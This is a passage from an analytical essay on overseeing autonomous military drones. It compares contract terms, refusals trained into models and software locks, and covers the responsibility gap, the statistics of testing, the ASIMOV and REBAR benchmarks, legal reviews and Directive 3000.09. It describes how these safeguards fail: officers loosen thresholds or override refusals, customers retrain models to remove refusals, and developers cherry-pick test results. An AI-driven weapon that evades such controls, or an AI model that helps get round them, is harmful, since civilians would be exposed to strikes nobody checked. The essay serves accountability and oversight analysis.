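Anthropic's two prohibitions were contract terms, but the refusals that worried the department came from the model itself. Contract terms, model refusals and locks in the drone's software each fail in a different way.

| | Contract term | Refusal trained into a model | Lock in the drone's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | When the supplier learns of a breach, or earlier if the customer complies | When the model receives a request | Just before the weapon fires |
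| What it depends on | The supplier knowing how the customer uses the product | The request revealing its purpose | Correct facts and settings |
| Likely failure | Nobody outside notices a secret breach | The model refuses a lawful request or answers a disguised one | The owner loosens the settings |
| How a customer removes it | Negotiates new terms or changes supplier | Retrains or replaces the model | Changes the code |

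A contract can specify a purpose that software cannot detect. A request to find the trucks in a photograph does not show whether the answer will go to an analyst or guide a missile. But a supplier can rarely see how its model is used on a classified network. Claude's terms did not keep it out of war. Freedom Bunker repeats a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed. That is not evidence of a breach, because supporting a war is different from running an autonomous weapon.

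A contract term that permits "any lawful use" adds no limit beyond the law, and no treaty bans fully autonomous weapons. A term that forbids these weapons only where the department's own policy requires human control would be almost as weak, because the department could change the policy without asking the supplier.

A contract and a technical limit work better together than either does alone. The contract could require a lock that keeps the weapon off until a person approves the target, and let an outside inspector test the lock before delivery and after each update. These measures don't help with parts that anyone can buy, such as the Nvidia modules found in Russian test drones.

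### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Even if its settings are securely locked and honestly chosen, a drone may kill civilians in a way nobody foresaw. Matthias calls the resulting problem a "responsibility gap". In his interview with Reisener and Lehr, he compares it to an earthquake that destroys a properly constructed building, where it would be unjust to blame anyone because nobody did anything wrong. He thinks the same can happen with a machine that learns and acts without supervision, because its programmers cannot predict every situation.

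The philosopher Robert Sparrow draws a stronger conclusion, that using fully autonomous robots in war is unethical. Arkin and colleagues present his argument in order to reject it. The rules of war require that someone be responsible for a possible war crime. If a fully autonomous robot commits one, the commander is the obvious person to blame, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to both the commander and the victims.

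Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, gives a real example of how hard it can be to decide who is responsible. American units in Iraq used software that recommended the safest routes for convoys, based on recorded attacks. One route was so dangerous that convoys stopped using it. With no convoys there were no new attacks, so the software began to rate the route as safe. It recommended the route to a convoy, and American soldiers died in an attack.

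The software worked as its designers intended, and nobody meant any harm, but people could have prevented the error. A designer could have counted attacks per convoy instead of total attacks, and a tester could have asked what happens when a road falls out of use. Whether either was negligent depends on what they could reasonably have foreseen. Investigation would probably narrow many supposed gaps in responsibility in the same way, though perhaps not those caused by a large neural network whose errors no test could have predicted.

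Pfaff warns that people could also exploit the gap by blaming machines for their own decisions, until nobody enforced the rules, even against humans. He would spread duties across designers, buyers, commanders and operators. Commanders and operators would have to understand how the machine works and be able to prevent violations. Where nobody can intervene, he argues, a force should use only systems it can trust to perform at least as well as soldiers. MacIntosh (2016) cites the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, who argues that existing law can determine who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

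Arkin and colleagues would not let the drone learn during a mission, so that its rules would be clear to an operator before that person explicitly accepted responsibility. But an operator who knows the rules and types a name on the final screen still cannot know that the recogniser will mistake a farmer's hoe for a rifle. The signature identifies someone to blame without giving that person more control, and it may draw attention away from whoever approved the recogniser.

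Part of the responsibility gap concerns only punishment. A state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces, so it can owe the victims compensation even when no court can convict an individual. Matthias suggests a similar arrangement for civilian machines, where insurance would pay for harm that is nobody's fault. Compensation helps victims' families, but it deters a commander only if the cost affects him or his superiors.

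The responsibility gap is smallest when someone has loosened a setting. If an officer lowers the certainty threshold from 95% to 80% to get more targets, the extra civilian deaths are a foreseeable result of an identifiable person's decision. Investigators can trace them to that officer only if the system recorded who changed the number, when and on whose orders, and if the unit that wanted the strikes could not delete the record.

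## Testing whether the software works

Arkin's group tested its governor in a few simulated missions, including the funeral and the convoy. The governor worked in those missions, but they don't show how often it would be wrong, because there were so few and the group chose them.

A governor can also pass a scenario for the wrong reason, as Arkin's did when it blocked an attack on the funeral because of the graves. Testers can expose such mistakes by changing one fact at a time. The verdict should change from "fire" to "hold" if a soldier raises his hands, but it should stay the same if his truck is green instead of brown. Nallur calls objective validation an unresolved problem and says that many developers instead count a system as a success if it resolves an ethical dilemma as expected.

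### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that software has a stated property in every case its model covers, including cases nobody thought to test. In one method, model checking, a tool explores every state that a model of the software can reach and looks for one that breaks the property.

Model checking catches errors like the faulty override formula in Arkin's design. To test the property "the weapon never unlocks while the operator's stop command is on", a model checker would try all four combinations of the governor's decision and the override, and report the one that unlocks the weapon after a stop command. A simulation would find the fault only if a run included that combination. The number of combinations doubles with each added true-or-false fact, reaching about a million for 20 facts, so tools for larger programs check groups of combinations together.

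In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) describe an earlier project in which they and two colleagues applied model checking to a decision program for an unmanned aircraft. In an emergency, a separate planner proposed several plans and labelled each with the principles it would break, such as a rule of the air or the duty not to collide with people. The decision program ranked the plans by a stated policy. The researchers proved that it would choose a plan that broke a principle only if every other available plan was worse under that policy.

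The proof assumes that the planner's labels are correct. If the planner labels a route "no collision" because it has missed a glider, the program will follow its policy correctly and the aircraft will still hit the glider. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the stated policy may also fail to reflect the values behind it. Nallur adds that the method assumes the designers foresaw the context in which the aircraft would operate.

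Dennis and Fisher respond by proposing a design in which several modules each assess the evidence on one issue, and an "arbiter" with readable rules makes the decision. Engineers can then prove properties of the arbiter and separately measure the accuracy of the modules. Dennis and Fisher do not claim that this solves the problem of accuracy.

They also warn that optimising several objectives at once makes a system harder to inspect and verify. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had to convert a robot's weighted scoring of actions into logical comparisons before they could verify the robot. A force that replaces fixed prohibitions with one adjustable score may therefore gain flexibility but lose the chance of a useful proof of how the software behaves.

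### How many clean tests are enough

If software fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent tests with no failures | Failure rate the tests cannot rule out |
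|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But a force that relied on 300 tests without a failure and then carried out 5,000 strikes could not rule out 50 failures. If one test fails, the force needs about 470 tests instead of 300 to bring the bound down to 1 in 100.

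At 20 live flights a day, a test range would need more than four years to complete 30,000. Developers therefore do most of their testing in simulators, where they can run that many overnight.

Arkin's standard compares software with soldiers, so testing it requires a different calculation. Suppose 2% of strikes by human crews are unlawful, compared with 1% of strikes by the software. Investigators would need to examine about 2,300 comparable strikes by each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence.

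### Why simulated runs count for less

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent, but simulated runs rarely are. A developer might build 300 scenes and run 100 variants of each, with small changes in the weather or the position of a car. If the drone handles all the variants of a scene the same way, the 30,000 runs carry only as much information as 300.

Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as

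*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of variants per scene and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 30,000 runs are worth about 594, and the bound is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. A clean record gives no way to measure *ρ*, because every result is the same. Testers would have to estimate it from earlier versions that failed, or assume the worst and count scenes.

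The tests may also include too few of the cases that matter most. If a soldier surrenders in one run out of 1,000, then 30,000 runs contain 30 surrenders, and the bound on the failure rate for that situation is 1 in 10. A reviewer should ask for a separate result for each kind of case the law treats differently. Even then, the results cover only the ways of surrendering that the designers thought to simulate.

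Testing many versions of a program and submitting one that passes weakens the evidence further. Suppose a team trains 100 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each one 300 times. About five will pass without a failure by luck. If the team submits one of those and reports only its 300 clean tests, the program looks safer than the 95 or so that failed, although it is no better. Tests that the team has never seen would correct this.

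A test result also applies only to the version and settings that were tested. Thirty thousand tests without a failure at a certainty threshold of 95% show little about a threshold of 80%, because at 95% the governor stopped the doubtful targets before any later check had to deal with them. If the governor has fixed rules, engineers can replay the recorded proposals under the new setting and see which verdicts change. Replaying is not enough after they retrain the controller, because the new program would fly a different route and see different things. The docking experiments described earlier showed how differently two programs from the same training set-up can behave.

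A force could collect more realistic cases by running the governor alongside human crews without connecting it to the weapons. Each time a crew considered a strike, the governor would record whether it would have allowed it. Investigators could then compare the crew's decision and the governor's with what they later found on the ground. This would test the governor on real sensor data before anyone's life depended on it, though it would not show how a drone behaves when it chooses where to fly and what to attack.

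### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

Software that fails 1% of the time in open desert is worse than software that fails 1% of the time in a crowded market, because the desert is an easier test. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for its ASIMOV programme, which aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or write their software. The contractors are CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales, which works with Arizona State University.

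The New Republic reports that DARPA's budget request listed $5 million for ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million in 2025. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." The programme has two phases over 24 months, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. The first contracts should therefore be close to finishing.

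*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant published result. It describes a test framework developed with DARPA money. The paper does not mention ASIMOV, but it has the same aims, and several of its authors work for Kitware. The framework divides five principles, such as reliability and traceability, into 135 things a simulator can record. It rates the difficulty of each based on conditions such as fog, altitude and the number of bystanders.

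The researchers tested the framework in 215 set-ups, across 12 levels of difficulty, on a simulated quadrotor that searched an area and reported military targets such as a mobile radar. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in the easier set-ups, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. Measuring only mission success would have missed this problem. Because the drone used a simple search program, the result shows that the framework can find such a fault, but not how common the fault is in military drones.

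REBAR's scoring can also hide a failure. A drone's overall score is the lowest difficulty among the items it passed. In the paper's worked example, a drone passes items of difficulty 30, 80 and 50 on its first run and scores 30. On the second run it fails the easiest item, which drops out of the calculation, and its score rises to 50. The failure appears only in a separate "confidence" figure, which falls from 100% to 67%.

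Diller and colleagues say they chose this method to record successes and failures separately. That is reasonable if everyone reads both numbers. But if a procurement contract required only a minimum average score of 40, this drone would qualify, while one that passed everything on both runs would score 30 and be rejected. Scoring any run with a failure as zero would prevent this, but it would also treat a trivial failure like a grave one.

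In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) of the University of New South Wales studied how to combine several ethical measures into one score. They compared two invented scenarios for an autonomous weapon. The first scored 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second scored 8 and 10. One weighting method put 54% of the weight on protecting friendly forces and ranked the first scenario as the better place to use the weapon. Another, which took account of an expert's expectations, gave that measure 7% and ranked the second scenario higher.

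The ranking changes when that weight passes about 46%, so the choice of method determined the result. The methods also give less weight to a measure that hardly varies, and Akay and colleagues accept that casualties would count for less if they were high in every scenario. That makes some sense for ranking scenarios that are all equally deadly, but a reviewer also has to decide whether to use the weapon at all. The paper assumes that somebody has already found a good way to measure proportionality, which is the harder problem.

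Drinkall calls benchmarks for military AI "necessary, though insufficient". They can reveal a system's tendencies before anyone uses it, but they cannot settle who is responsible for its actions or fully predict what it will do in real conditions. ASIMOV may have another weakness. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work, but a drone should not earn credit for faithfully carrying out an unlawful intention.

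DARPA plans to make the tools public. Outsiders could then check the scoring, but developers could also train their drones on the published scenarios until the scores meant little. Publishing the method but keeping a fresh set of scenarios secret would preserve most of the benefit of openness.

### Legal review of new weapons

Governments also require a weapon to pass checks before their forces may use it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

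The treaty does not set out a review method or require states to publish their findings, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough a review was. States argue that a full report would reveal how to defeat the weapon. They could still publish their procedures, as some do, and the conditions they attached to an approval.

Legal reviews designed for rifles and shells are also hard to apply to autonomous drones. A lawyer can approve a rifle without predicting every shot because a soldier will judge each one. When a drone selects its own targets, part of that judgment is built into the software, and the drone's lawfulness may depend on a threshold that an officer can change the next day. Reviewers can address this by approving the drone only for stated settings, targets and places, and by requiring a new review when any of these changes. A force that updates its software every week would then need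 a new review every week, which gives it a reason to classify most updates as minor.

An American memorandum on weapons that defend against drones shows how pressure for speed affects the reviews themselves. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued the memorandum in November as a "corrected copy".

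The order does not cover strike drones, and there is a good case for haste when a base is under attack. The department says in its release, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, that the order does not authorise violations of law or compromises to safety. The ten days start only when the lawyers have the test results. But an official who refuses a request must send a written explanation to a central task force, and the release describes no similar duty for approvals. If the same rules applied to strike drones, an unsure reviewer would find it easier to approve.

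### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, last updated in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban them. Senior officials must review a weapon before development and again before deployment unless it qualifies for an exemption. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

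The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", though people often describe it as a rule that a human must approve every strike. The Washington think tank CSIS points this out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. A commander who chose an area and a type of target an hour before the attack might satisfy the directive. Critics think the word "appropriate" can permit almost anything. Defenders can answer that a missile-defence gun and a drone that hunts people need different amounts of supervision, and that one fixed rule would suit neither. The wording is workable if the senior reviewers write down what they considered appropriate for each weapon and why.

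The policy may have changed several times in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a January memorandum on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. The hedge is justified, because the directive itself was still in place in June. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so a reviewer should establish which version applied when officials approved a particular drone.

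A yearly review could keep the rules up to date with the technology, or it could give each administration a regular chance to loosen them. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the same presidential memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it is reliable and controllable. These aims conflict whenever testing takes longer than the schedule allows.

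American targeting doctrine has moved further towards autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The revision says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but it also calls for clear ethical guidelines. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This account of current practice is compatible with the doctrine's description of possible future systems.

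Definitions limit what the senior review covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the department to treat all the software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Otherwise, officials could examine a drone carefully without ever reviewing the system, such as Lavender, that supplied its targets.

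### What a reviewer should ask for

Records of refusals and overrides can help explain why a drone is carrying out more strikes. Suppose a drone's controller proposed 100 strikes in January. The governor refused 40 and officers overrode five of those refusals, so the drone carried out 65. In June the controller again proposed 100, the governor refused ten and officers overrode none, so the drone carried out 90.

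The controller may have learned to propose better strikes, or someone may have loosened the settings. Engineers can find out which by replaying January's proposals under June's settings. If the governor still refuses about 40 of them, the controller has changed. If it now refuses only 12, the settings explain most of the increase, and the overrides have disappeared because officers no longer need them.

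To learn who died, the reviewer needs to compare the official assessment of each strike with the casualties found by people outside the unit, because refusals and overrides do not show this. The table lists what to ask at each stage.

| Stage | What to ask | Evidence that would answer | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Does each coded condition match the legal rule it stands for? | A lawyer's comparison of the two, with tests that change one fact at a time | The verdict stays "fire" when a soldier raises his hands |
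| Facts | How often does the drone mistake civilians for targets where it will fly? | Error rates from that area for each group of civilians, with the date of calibration | The developer offers only an overall accuracy figure |
| Strike checks | Did the software compare other weapons and consider waiting? | Logs of refusals, rejected options and forecast harm | Strikes with a forecast of no deaths keep killing people |
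| Response to harm | Who looks for deaths that the drone's sensors missed? | Site visits and outside reports matched to each strike | Outside investigators find many deaths that official records omit |
| Training | How often does the controller propose forbidden strikes? | Simulated runs with the filter off, including scenes the developers have not seen | The score rises while the time spent checking targets falls |
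| Settings | Which numbers have changed since the last review, and who changed them? | A signed log and a replay of old proposals | The same proposals now produce more strikes |
| Overrides | Who unlocked forbidden strikes, and for what reason? | Complete records held outside the unit | Overrides become routine, or vanish just after someone loosens a setting |
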